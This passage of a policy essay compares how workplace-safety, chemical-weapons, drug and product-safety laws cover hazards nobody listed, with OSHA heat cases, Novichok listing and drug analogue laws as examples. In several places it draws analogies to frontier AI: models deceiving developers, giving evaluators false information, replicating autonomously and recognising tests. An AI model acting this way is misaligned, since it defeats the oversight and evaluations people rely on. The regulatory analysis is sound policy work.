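| 10,000 | $20 million | $101 million |

A specific rule is cheaper than a broad test when there are more than 1,000 cases. Heat endangers workers every summer, so by this reasoning it should have a specific rule. Few employers keep killer whales, so a broad test makes more sense for the dangers of working with them. Kaplow adds that court decisions can gradually turn a broad test into something like a rule, which lowers the cost of later cases.

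The example assumes that officials know enough to write the rule. In *Incomplete Law* (2003), Katharina Pistor and Chenggang Xu argue instead that lawmakers can never foresee every case, so somebody must have the power to extend the law to new ones. A law may be incomplete because it lists forbidden acts and misses some, or because, like a general duty, it describes an outcome to avoid without naming the acts that cause it.

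Courts can fill these gaps only when someone brings a case, usually after the harm has occurred. A regulator can investigate and intervene earlier. Pistor and Xu favour giving regulators this power where the potential harm is large and officials can describe the dangerous conduct well enough to avoid blocking a lot of harmless activity. OSHA can both write standards in advance and cite employers under the general duty when no standard applies.

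### The American clause, word by word

The general duty clause is a single sentence in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Employers can contest a citation before a judge and then before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent panel. OSHRC restated what OSHA must prove in a 2023 decision on heat, *Secretary of Labor v. United States Postal Service*. Each requirement comes from a few words of the clause.

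| Words of the clause | What they mean in practice |
|---|---|
| "free from" | OSHA must identify a feasible measure that would remove the hazard or materially reduce it |
| "recognized" | The employer or its industry knew about the hazard |
| "hazards" | The conditions posed a significant risk, not just a possibility of harm |
| "causing or are likely to cause" | If an accident happened, serious injury would be the likely result, even if the accident itself was unlikely |
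| "death or serious physical harm" | Minor injuries and purely financial losses don't count |
| "his employees" | The duty does not protect customers or the public |

OSHA must also show that the employer knew of the dangerous conditions, or could have known with reasonable care.

The general duty clause can cover rare events, and the more severe the possible harm, the less likely it has to be. OSHRC has held that having only one drowning in fifty years did not make the risk of drowning insignificant, and it held the same about one shooting in 45 years at a security company.

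The general duty clause can also reach hazards that no committee would think to list. After a killer whale killed a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida in 2010, OSHA cited the company under the clause, although the agency had no standard for working with whales. A federal appeals court upheld the citation in 2014, so SeaWorld had to keep trainers behind a barrier or at a minimum distance from the whales.

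A general duty can cut the absorption lag to zero, because it needs no amendment to cover a hazard that experts have just described. But it applies only to "recognized" hazards, so it can't require protection before either the employer or its industry knows of the danger. If frontier AI developers had been under a comparable duty, deceptive behaviour and autonomous replication could have counted as recognised by 2023, when researchers published tests for both. It would have been much harder to prove that either was likely to cause serious physical harm.

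### Heat at the foundry

Heat illness is a good test of OSHA's general duty clause because the danger is well known and OSHA has never had a standard for it. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) recommended one in 1972. If we count that as the year the hazard was recognized, the lag between recognition and a standard is already 54 years.

In July 1977 a worker at the Duriron Company's foundry in Dayton, Ohio, began to black out after about ninety minutes at a casting machine. He had never done such a hot job before, and nobody had warned him about the heat. The next day he passed out. An OSHA inspector measured an average of 95°F (35°C) near the machine, and the area had at times reached 115°F (46°C).

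A judge threw out the citation, but the panel reinstated it in 1983. According to OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. The Duriron Company, Inc*, the company's own job description warned of "extreme heat", and its foremen had learned about heat stroke in first aid classes. An expert testified that foundry managers knew of the danger. The panel thought serious injury was especially likely because a worker who fainted could fall into molten metal or moving machinery.

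The company could have introduced new workers to the heat gradually and told them about its effects. It had covered the tub of molten metal after the inspection. The panel fined it $200, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1984, seven years after the worker collapsed.

The clause had reached an unlisted hazard within five years of NIOSH's recommendation, though the case took longer to finish. The clause could also support a much larger penalty. In OSHRC (2014), a judge found that the US Postal Service had willfully failed to protect employees from extreme heat. OSHA had proposed a fine of $70,000.

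### A death on a roof in Ohio

On 1 August 2012, a 60-year-old temporary worker started his first day with A.H. Sturgill Roofing. The foreman had him push pieces of the old roof over the edge into a dumpster because it was the easiest task, and told him to drink water and rest when he needed to. Shortly before noon he collapsed, with a body temperature of 105.4°F (40.8°C). He died three weeks later, and the coroner attributed his death to complications of heat stroke.

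A judge upheld OSHA's citation, but in February 2019 OSHRC threw it out by two votes to one in *Secretary of Labor v. A.H. Sturgill Roofing, Inc*. The air temperature had been only 82°F (28°C) when the man collapsed. OSHRC rejected OSHA's main evidence of a hazard, a National Weather Service chart that combines temperature and humidity into a heat index. The chart's warnings apply to "prolonged exposure or strenuous activity", and OSHA had not shown what "prolonged" meant or that the work was strenuous. The index had been in the lowest warning range for two of the crew's five hours.

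The panel also found that OSHA had failed to prove a remedy. OSHA had proposed several measures, including rest breaks, monitoring and gradual exposure for new workers. The majority treated these as alternatives, so the company needed to have adopted only one. The company had given the new man the lightest job and let him take extra breaks, and OSHA never specified how much less time he should have spent on the roof.

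Commissioner Cynthia Attwood dissented. The crew would have worked at least two more hours in the heat if the man had not collapsed, and the foreman had said the roof was about ten degrees hotter than the ground. Attwood also thought it illogical to treat the measures as alternatives, because drinking water doesn't remove the need for suitable clothing or gradual exposure. The dissent is more convincing on that point, because no single precaution prevents heat stroke. If the measures were alternatives, a company could adopt only the cheapest and leave most of the danger in place.

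### The Postal Service cases

In the summer of 2016, seven letter carriers in five cities fell ill on their rounds, and OSHA issued the Postal Service five citations. The panel ruled on all five in February 2023, and this time it accepted that the heat was a hazard. OSHA's experts had relied on their own research as well as the weather chart, and one of the Postal Service's experts largely agreed with them.

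The Postal Service had also called an econometrician, who testified that the odds of heat illness on any one carrier's working day were too small to be statistically significant. For the risk to pass that test, 5% of carriers would have had to fall ill every working day, which would mean millions of cases a year among about 300,000 carriers. The panel rejected the test and repeated that OSHA need not calculate the probability of harm.

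OSHA still lost four of the five cases, because it had not shown that its remedies were affordable. It did not estimate the cost of rest breaks, shorter hours outdoors or gradual exposure. The only estimate came from a Postal Service economist, who said that one extra five-minute break a day and a programme of gradual exposure would cost about $100 million a year. OSHA's experts had said carriers might need 15 to 45 minutes of rest every hour. The Postal Service was losing billions of dollars and expected to run out of cash in 2024.

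In the fifth case, from Des Moines, Iowa, one supervisor had received no training on heat illness. The panel concluded that training everyone was feasible, and OSHRC sent the case back to the judge. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, Commissioner Amanda Wood Laihow called "excessive heat" a vague term that "leaves employers guessing" and pointed out that the decisions set no criteria for it.

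Kaplow's hope that court decisions would make a broad test more precise has only partly come true for heat. After four decades of cases, employers know that heat can be a hazard under the clause and that training helps their defence. They still don't know at what temperature the duty begins or how much rest is enough.

### The heat rule in 2026

OSHA's heat inspections lead to far more warning letters than general duty citations. According to figures that MANCOMM, a seller of safety-compliance products, attributes to OSHA, the agency conducted about 7,000 heat inspections between April 2022 and December 2024. It sent 1,392 hazard warning letters and issued 60 general duty citations, fewer than one per hundred inspections. Many of the workplaces may have been safe, but the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *OSHA Refines Heat Enforcement Strategy While Federal Heat Rule Remains Pending* notes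 that inspectors may send a letter when they cannot establish every element of a violation.

OSHA proposed a heat standard in August 2024. It would require safety measures from a heat index of 80°F (27°C) and further measures above 90°F (32°C) (Garza 2026, *Congress may kill the federal heat rule before OSHA can*). Employers would also have to introduce workers to heat gradually. About three-quarters of workplace heat deaths occur in the first week on the job. The heat index on the Ohio roof peaked at about 85°F (29°C), so the proposed rule would have applied that morning without any dispute over a weather chart.

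OSHA's heat standard is still unfinished. The government's July 2026 agenda listed a supplementary proposal for December 2026 and final action for October 2027, according to AIHA's *Regulatory Agenda Previews OSHA Actions on Emergency Response, Substance-Specific Standards* (2026). Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official quoted in the trade magazine ISHN, expects a weaker version. Seven states have issued their own heat rules.

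Congress may block the standard. Aggregates and Mining Today's *Bill Aimed at Ending OSHA Efforts to Finalize Proposed Heat Rule* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in November 2025 would bar OSHA from finalising it or "any substantially similar standard". A House committee approved the bill in July 2026 on a party-line vote. The bill would leave the general duty in place, so OSHA could still cite employers over heat but would have to prove each case from the beginning.

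OSHA renewed its heat inspection programme in April 2026 through a directive, *National Emphasis Program* (2026). Employers have to choose how to measure heat. *The Heat Stress Standard and the Employer's Decision Dilemma* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) suggests that the choice between the heat index and wet bulb globe temperature, which also reflects sunshine and wind, may matter more than the regulation.

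### The attempt to narrow the clause

OSHA has also proposed to limit its own use of the general duty. Its proposal in the Federal Register, *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025), would exempt risks that are integral to a professional or performance-based occupation and that an employer can't eliminate without fundamentally altering the activity. It adopts the reasoning of Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, who argued in his SeaWorld dissent that Congress had not meant the clause's vague words to let officials redesign football or whale shows.

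OSHA estimates that the exemption would affect only about 1,500 employees. But the list of exempt sectors is open-ended, and The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* warns that the Labor Department could extend the exemption to others. Sidley's *OSHA Schedules Public Hearings on Deregulatory Proposals* (2026) lists the proposal among the subjects of hearings that OSHA scheduled to open on 19 August 2026.

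Heat shows why the exemption's wording matters. In the roofing case, Chairman Heather MacDougall wrote separately that excessive heat is "inherent in the performance of outdoor work". A roofer's employer can't eliminate summer heat, but it can provide shade and shorten a new worker's first shift without changing the job. The exemption would probably not cover heat if regulators ask whether an employer can reduce the danger, but it might if they ask only whether the employer can eliminate it. OSHA has not defined the key terms.

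### Britain's duty to do what is reasonably practicable

Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 followed Lord Robens's government inquiry, which concluded that the country had too many detailed safety laws. The Act requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". It also protects members of the public whom the work puts at risk.

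British courts compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it. Under a 1949 coal-mining case, an employer may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a guard rail costs £3,000 and prevents expected harm worth £2,000. The rail would fail a simple cost-benefit test, but the law would probably require it.

The British Act differs most from the American clause in its burden of proof. A British prosecutor must show that the employer exposed people to a real risk. The employer must then prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In the American roofing case, OSHA lost partly because it could not specify how long a new worker should have stayed in the sun. Under the British Act, the company would have had to show that it could not reasonably have shortened his day.

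The Postal Service would also have found it harder to defend itself in Britain. The regulator there, the Health and Safety Executive, advises that an employer's ability to pay is not a factor in deciding what is reasonably practicable. The Postal Service could have argued that the breaks cost far more than they were worth, but its poor finances would not have been a defence.

British prosecutors can act before anyone is injured. London's Science Museum allowed legionella bacteria to grow in its cooling system and, when prosecuted, argued that nobody had shown that the bacteria escaped into the street. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 1993 because exposing the public to the possibility of danger was enough to convict.

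Fatal injuries to British employees fell by 73% between 1974 and 2007, according to the regulator. This shows that deaths can fall in a country that relies heavily on a general duty, but not how much of the fall the duty caused. Coal mining and heavy industry shrank over the same period, and Britain kept writing specific regulations on dangers such as asbestos. Workplace deaths also fell steeply in the United States, where the general duty is narrower.

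### Is it fair to punish an employer under a vague duty?

Employers object that a general duty lets an inspector decide after an accident what the employer should have done before it. MacDougall called excessive heat a "moving target" that left the roofing company without fair notice of its obligations. The objection has a constitutional basis in the United States, where due process requires a law to give people reasonable warning of what it forbids.

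Duriron made a version of this argument in the foundry case, saying that OSHA was enforcing a NIOSH heat recommendation it had never adopted as a standard. The panel replied that OSHA had used the recommendation only as evidence that heat was dangerous and that industry knew it. If OSHA couldn't do that, recommending a standard would stop it from acting on the hazard, and OSHA takes nearly eight years on average to finish a standard. The Sixth Circuit agreed in *The Duriron Company, Inc. v. Secretary of Labor* (1984), and added that the other evidence would have been enough without the recommended limits.

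The word "recognized" also answers part of the objection, because an employer can't claim to be surprised by a danger that it or its industry already knew about. But it can also discourage companies from investigating dangers. The appeals court counted Duriron's own precautions as evidence that it recognised the hazard, so a company that looks into a danger may make itself easier to cite. Staying ignorant might therefore protect a company from citation, unless the rest of its industry already knows about the hazard.

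An employer can know about a hazard without knowing what to do about it. In the SeaWorld case, the court thought the company could have anticipated the remedy, since it had taken similar measures after earlier incidents. In the roofing case, the foreman knew the day would be hot, but neither the clause nor OSHA's case specified how long a newcomer could safely work. OSHA now says that a heat standard "would more clearly set forth enforceable employer obligations", as quoted in Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda*. But the sponsor of the bill to block that standard calls it "rigid" and "one-size-fits-all", according to Garza.

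British judges have accepted an even less specific duty. In 2002, the Court of Appeal held that requiring the employer to prove its defence did not violate the right to a fair trial, partly because the employer had chosen to run the business and was best placed to know what precautions were possible. In 2008, the House of Lords ruled that prosecutors need not identify the exact failure that caused an accident, but must give the employer enough detail to prepare a defence.

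Britain also gives employers more notice of what is expected of them through approved codes of practice. A company that ignores a relevant code must show that it met its duty in another way. But a code can also limit what employers are required to do. In 2011 the Supreme Court considered claims from knitting workers whose hearing was damaged in factories where the noise was below the 90-decibel limit in a 1972 code. The claims arose under older factory legislation, not the 1974 Act. A majority held that ordinary employers had been entitled to rely on the code until the late 1980s, although experts already knew that quieter noise could damage some people's hearing.

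## What happens when a list is backed by a catch-all clause?

A catch-all clause can make a new danger illegal before anyone lists it, but somebody has to prove that the clause applies. The nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury in 2018 was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of nerve agents, yet using it already broke the treaty. Adding it to the list later made it subject to declarations and inspections. Drug laws have had more trouble with catch-alls. American prosecutors have to show that an unlisted drug resembles a listed one, and new drugs kept appearing in Britain after Parliament banned nearly all of them in advance.

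### Banning chemicals by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements it. The treaty defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. Every such chemical is a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and riot control by police.

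Diplomats call this definition the general purpose criterion. A waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine, but the same gas in an artillery shell is a chemical weapon. The types and quantities of chemicals must also suit the stated purpose, so a laboratory that says it tests gas masks can't justify a stockpile large enough to use in battle.

The treaty also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that countries must declare and inspectors may check. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with few or no known uses except in chemical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*. The ban doesn't depend on the schedules, so it can cover a new chemical that doesn't resemble any listed one.

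### Novichok before and after listing

Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed during the Cold War. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) cites published claims about them going back to the 1990s. The OPCW's scientific advisers examined the subject in 2011, but the published chemical structures contradicted each other and nobody could verify them.

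Britain accused Russia of the Salisbury attack, and Russia called the accusation unfounded. Their dispute was over who was responsible, because the general purpose criterion left little doubt that the attack was illegal. In June 2018 the same nerve agent poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed listing two families of Novichoks that October. Russia made a rival proposal covering five groups of chemicals. The OPCW's Executive Council approved the first proposal and rejected the second, mainly because one of the Russian groups did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia and Burundi objected, which sent both proposals to the full conference of members. Russia dropped the disputed group, and the conference adopted the rest of both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect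 on 7 June 2020.

The absorption lag was two years and three months from the Salisbury attack, or just over nine years from the advisers' first look in 2011. The treaty banned Novichoks as weapons throughout that time, so the lag mattered less than a lag in an ordinary list would. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explains what changed for countries that work with the chemicals.

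| Activity | Before listing | After listing |
|---|---|---|
| Using a Novichok as a weapon | Illegal | Illegal |
| Making or storing it as a weapon | Illegal | Illegal |
| Making a small amount to test protective equipment | Legal, mostly without Schedule 1 declarations | Legal at a declared facility that is open to inspection |
| Sending it to another member country | Legal for permitted purposes, without Schedule 1 notice | Legal for permitted purposes, if both countries notify the OPCW |

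The prohibition rests on the general purpose criterion, and inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look. The toxicologist Alastair Hay, quoted by The Wire, said that listing let the OPCW "keep tabs on these chemicals". An inspector who finds an undeclared Schedule 1 chemical at a laboratory can report a problem without knowing the chemical's intended use. Listing also led the OPCW to add some of the new chemicals to the reference database its laboratories use to identify samples.

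The new duties were not retroactive. Countries' first reports covered work from 7 June 2020 onwards, so a laboratory that had studied Novichoks for years did not have to describe its earlier work.

### Three hundred billion chemicals, and one that was missing

The American, Canadian and Dutch proposal tried to anticipate variants. It defined each family by a common core with four attachments, which could be carbon chains of up to ten atoms. Kelle estimates how many chemicals fit, leaving out attachments that contain rings:

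- There are 879 possible chains.
- Two of the positions can hold a single hydrogen atom instead, which gives 880 options each.
- The other two chains hang from the same nitrogen atom, so their order doesn't matter, which gives 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760 pairs.

880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 300 billion

With rings and salts included, the number of chemicals covered has no limit. Russia's version of the same two families allowed chains of only one or two carbon atoms and covered seven chemicals.

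Critics said the broad version probably included substances with fairly low toxicity, and that two families might still not be enough. The second criticism proved correct within three months. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of two of the new entries but fell under neither. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) notes that the general purpose criterion still covered it.

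Would-be poisoners can learn which molecules are worth making from a precise list entry, but not from a ban based on purpose. Countries repeatedly raised this concern about listing during the negotiations.

### When nobody can prove the purpose

Navalny survived, but died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, the FCDO's *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026) said that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison found in South American frogs, and that poisoning was "highly likely" the cause of death. Russia says he died naturally.

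The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention both cover a poison like this, because both ban toxins according to their intended use. But the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention has no inspection system. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) argues that this is why the five governments took the case to the OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty's schedules list few toxins, however, so routine inspections would probably not have found the poison beforehand.

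That leaves an investigation after the event, which the suspected state can obstruct. After the 2020 poisoning, Russia proposed a visit by OPCW experts that never took place. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries formally asked Russia four questions, and according to Kelle, the documents Russia sent back did not answer them. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but governments have been reluctant to use this power.

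The limit on quantities also helps less in a case like this. It can expose a stockpile meant for a war, but an assassin needs very little, perhaps no more than a research laboratory could plausibly hold. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* notes that everything depends on whether someone made the chemical in order to kill. Britain has since acted outside the treaty by imposing sanctions on two Russian researchers (The Jerusalem Post, *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*).

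### Listing drugs one at a time or by family

Drug makers can alter a banned molecule slightly and keep most of its effect, so a government that lists drugs one at a time is always behind them. Cases involving a listed drug are easy to prosecute, though, because a laboratory only has to identify the substance.

Listing a whole chemical family covers variants in advance. Britain has done this under its Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, which by 2018 covered more than 500 new psychoactive substances (recently developed recreational drugs) (Home Office, 2018). Synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, show the limits of the method. Britain listed a first generation of them in 2009, a second in 2013 and a third in December 2016. The third listing was so broad that the government had to exempt several compounds with medical uses.

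Temporary listing restricts a drug while experts gather evidence about it. British ministers can ban the supply of a drug for 12 months without a full assessment of its harms. In the United States, the Drug Enforcement Administration can list a drug for two years and extend the listing by one more year. These powers shorten the wait for restrictions, but someone still has to notice each new drug.

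### How similar is "substantially similar"?

Congress added a catch-all to the federal drug lists in 1986. Under the Analogue Act, courts treat an unlisted drug as if it were on Schedule I, the strictest list, if the seller intends people to consume it and the drug meets the Act's definition of an analogue. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug on Schedule I or II. It must also have a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The statute joins the conditions on structure and effect with "or", but in the leading case the government accepted that it had to prove both.

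That case began in 2011, when Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a video store in Virginia. The store paid $15 a gram and charged its customers $30 to $70. McFadden's labels often read "not for human consumption" or stated that the product contained no listed drugs or analogues of them.

A jury convicted McFadden after the judge told it, in effect, that he need not have known the powders were controlled. In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that this was wrong. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court requires prosecutors to prove one of two things:

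- The defendant knew that the substance was controlled, even without knowing what it was.
- The defendant knew the features that made it an analogue, even without knowing the law.

The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the error had affected the verdict. It also answered the complaint that the Analogue Act is too vague, reasoning that requiring knowledge protects people who break the law by accident. McFadden's labels may have hurt him on this point, since they copied the Act's wording and he therefore probably knew about the Act.

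Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the result but thought that knowing a drug's name should not be enough to convict someone. He gave the example of dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, two cough suppressants that some people take for pleasure. Only hydrocodone is a controlled substance, and few people without medical training would know that.

The ruling left "substantially similar" undefined. NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, argued in its brief supporting McFadden, *McFadden v. United States* (2015), that appeals courts use markedly different tests because scientists have no agreed one. The association has an obvious interest, but the Act doesn't contain a measure of similarity either. Two chemists can disagree about the same pair of molecules, and a jury then has to decide which chemist is right.

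Listing a drug ends that argument. The Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily listed two of McFadden's three drugs in October 2011 and the third in 2014. After each listing, prosecutors in new cases only had to identify the drug and prove what the seller knew.

### Britain's blanket ban

Britain dropped the test of similarity. Since May 2016 the Psychoactive Substances Act has banned the supply of any substance that affects a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act lists what remains allowed, including alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. Possession is a crime only in prisons and other places of custody.

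Prosecutors still need evidence that a drug is psychoactive. A forensic laboratory matches the sample to a known chemical. If nobody has tested that chemical's effects before, the police need new tests and expert statements before they decide whether to pursue a prosecution. Sellers of nitrous oxide (laughing gas) argued that it was an exempt medicine, and others argued that it was not psychoactive. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments. Defendants also unsuccessfully challenged the laboratory tests for synthetic cannabinoids. Scottish prosecutors could not begin prosecuting until May 2017 because Scottish law requires corroborated evidence, which took a year to prepare.

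The Home Office's official evaluation, *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), found that open sale had largely ended. Police reported that 31 specialist shops had closed and 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs. Of 104 British websites that sold them, 17 moved elsewhere in the EU and only three others were still active in August 2017.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
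|---|---|---|
| Drugs identified in Britain for the first time | 8 in 2015/16 | 8 in 2016/17 |
| Users who last bought from a shop | 25% in 2015/16 | 13% in 2016/17 |
| Users who last bought from a stranger | 2% in 2015/16 | 8% in 2016/17 |
| Deaths linked to new drugs, England and Wales | 123 in 2016 | 61 in 2017 |

These comparisons are rough. The sources of drug samples changed from year to year, and the later survey also asked about nitrous oxide. The death figures, from The Week's *What are legal highs and has the government ban worked?*, compare 2017 with a year when the ban was in force for seven months. Deaths rose significantly in Scotland, and the use of synthetic cannabinoids in prisons continued or increased.

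Use among adults fell considerably, mostly among people aged 16 to 24, and the Home Office thinks the ban was probably a large part of the reason. Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) interprets the Home Office's review as an admission of extensive failure, citing the move of trade to street dealers and the continuing "cat and mouse" game with new drugs. The two interpretations are compatible, since the ban was effective against sales in shops but did little to stop new drugs from being developed.

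One explanation the Home Office offers for the new drugs is that the older law, which covers listed drugs, has heavier penalties. In 2017 the average prison sentence for possessing an unlisted drug with intent to supply was 10 months. Production and supply offences for listed drugs brought an average of 15 to 45 months, depending on the drug's class, so a seller still gained by staying off the list. Chemists supplying the world market may also be designing drugs to avoid other countries' laws.

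The list remained in use after the blanket ban. England and Wales had 215 prosecutions under the ban in 2017, compared with about 42,000 under the 1971 Act. The government moved 29 more drugs onto the older list in June 2017 and added nitrous oxide in November 2023, which made possession a crime as well as supply.

Temporary listing could also leave a gap between the two laws. In December 2016 the government's drug advisers recommended temporary listing for a synthetic opioid and a group of sedatives. The minister refused because listing a drug removes it from the blanket ban, and temporary listing does not make possession an offence. Temporary listing would therefore have let prisoners hold the drugs legally until the permanent listing six months later.

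### A clause that feeds the list

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, lets officials identify "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer or build up in the body. Under a catch-all clause, they can add others case by case if scientific evidence of probable serious effects gives rise to "an equivalent level of concern".

In 2019 officials used this clause to list HFPO-DA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings, partly because it persists in the environment and spreads easily in water. The manufacturer, Chemours, sued and lost. Once the substance was listed, companies had to tell business customers if their products contained it, but the clause imposed no such duty before then. Tying the duty to the list gives companies clear notice and avoids arguments in court about what they should have guessed. However, it also means the clause imposes no such duty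 while officials collect their evidence, which is when a catch-all is most useful.

### What someone has to prove

| Rule | Proof needed for an unlisted case | Hardest when |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The chemical is toxic and someone intended a prohibited use | The amount is small, the chemical has lawful uses and the suspect controls the site |
| US Analogue Act | Similar structure and effect, intended consumption, and the seller's knowledge | Chemists disagree about similarity |
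| British blanket ban | The substance affects the mind, and the seller knew or should have known that people would probably take it for that effect | Nobody has tested the substance |
| REACH | Officials show equivalent concern, then list the substance | Data on its effects are missing |

Lists spare people most of this work, especially when the catch-all depends on someone's intentions, because identifying a molecule doesn't reveal why anyone made it. Britain's ban depends mainly on effects, which a laboratory can measure, and British courts have had little difficulty deciding what it covers.

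The same choice arises with AI systems. A rule against models that intend to deceive their developers would require proof of intent, which Anthropic's researchers sometimes could not agree on when they studied the break-ins. A rule against giving evaluators false information about a test would be easier to apply. Autonomous replication is closer to the drug cases, because investigators can look for a running copy if they have access to the computers that might hold it.

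A catch-all may also make it easier to neglect the list. The OPCW's advisers had discussed Novichoks seven years before the Salisbury attack, but no country proposed listing them until after it. The lack of reliable data was one reason, and the existing ban may have made listing seem less urgent. When the advisers reviewed the agents again in 2018, they still could not find verifiable information on how toxic they were, how to detect them or how to treat victims.

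## Can a required search for hazards find what a list leaves out?

Meat processors, chemical plants and carmakers must follow rules that require them to look for hazards, including ones the rules don't name. Such a search can find dangers that no committee has listed, but the people doing it may have reasons not to look hard. Britain's Ministry of Defence had a recent safety study of its Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing everyone on board.

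### Rules that require a plan

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by where they intervene in a firm's work. A technology-based rule tells a firm which equipment or methods to use. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on emissions. A management-based rule requires the firm to study its own operations and write a plan. The voluntary standard ISO/IEC 42001 also works this way.

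American meat inspectors used to rely on looking at carcasses and smelling them, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to use a method called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). Each plant must:

1. chart every stage of production and work out what could go wrong there
2. choose the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, such as cooking
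3. set a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature
4. check the limits on a schedule and keep records
5. find and fix the cause when a reading breaks a limit, and keep the affected food off the market

OSHA has required a similar analysis from plants that handle dangerous chemicals since 1992. Coglianese and Lazer expect such rules to work best where the government can't easily measure the result, and where firms differ so much or change so fast that no single technology would suit them all. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. Nobody can directly measure how likely a model is to deceive its developers, and training methods change quickly.

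The regulator must also be able to check the work, because a firm may be better off not knowing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a study of a firm's processes will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average. Now add a 10% chance that it reveals a danger that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix:

0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

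The firm now loses money on average by looking for hazards, even if the study is free. Coglianese and Lazer use these figures to show why enforcing only the follow-up can discourage the search. They think regulators will usually have to enforce both the search and the follow-up. Firms may also omit hazards from their plans that an inspector is unlikely to spot, although those are the hazards for which the regulator most needs the firm's expertise.

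The early record of HACCP was poor. The Food and Drug Administration could inspect fish processors only once a year, and in about half of the inspections the chosen product line wasn't running. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that didn't comply. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all the plans.

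A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals had more success, although it requires firms to plan reductions but not to make them. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Many of those projects probably saved money, which gave firms their own reason to proceed. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such methods deserve more use but are not reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

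### Harm without a fault

A car's driving system can cause an accident even when every part works as its designers intended. A camera system might fail to recognise a pedestrian carrying a large box. The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448, which ISO published in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, covers harm from incomplete requirements or the system's technical limits. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), these weaknesses produce dangerous behaviour only in particular circumstances, known as triggering conditions.

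ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four classes. The examples here are invented.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car brakes | Low sun blinds the camera, and the engineers know it |
| **Unknown** | An odd situation that nobody tested, but the car copes | An odd situation that nobody tested, and the car doesn't brake |

The goal is to shrink both hazardous classes, especially the unknown one. Engineers first describe what the system should do and where it will operate, then look for hazards and triggering conditions. They change the design where necessary, perhaps by restricting the system to daylight use, then verify that it handles the known hazardous scenarios.

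In the next step, validation, the developer searches widely for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of. Any that it finds become known, as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) explains, and the developer can then fix them. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes this as moving hazards from unknown unsafe to known unsafe, then to known safe. The developer must also keep monitoring cars on the road, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

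Some unknown scenarios will remain, and the developer has to show by statistical testing that the risk from them is low enough (*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024). This takes a lot of driving. If dangerous events happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is

P(no events) = e^(−rate × n)

If test cars drive *n* hours without an event of a given kind, we can be 95% confident that such events happen less than about 3 ÷ *n* times per hour. Showing with that confidence that they happen less than once in a million hours would take about three million hours of driving without one.

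The calculation holds only if the test driving resembles ordinary driving. More hours of testing would not make the sample representative for an AI model that recognises tests.

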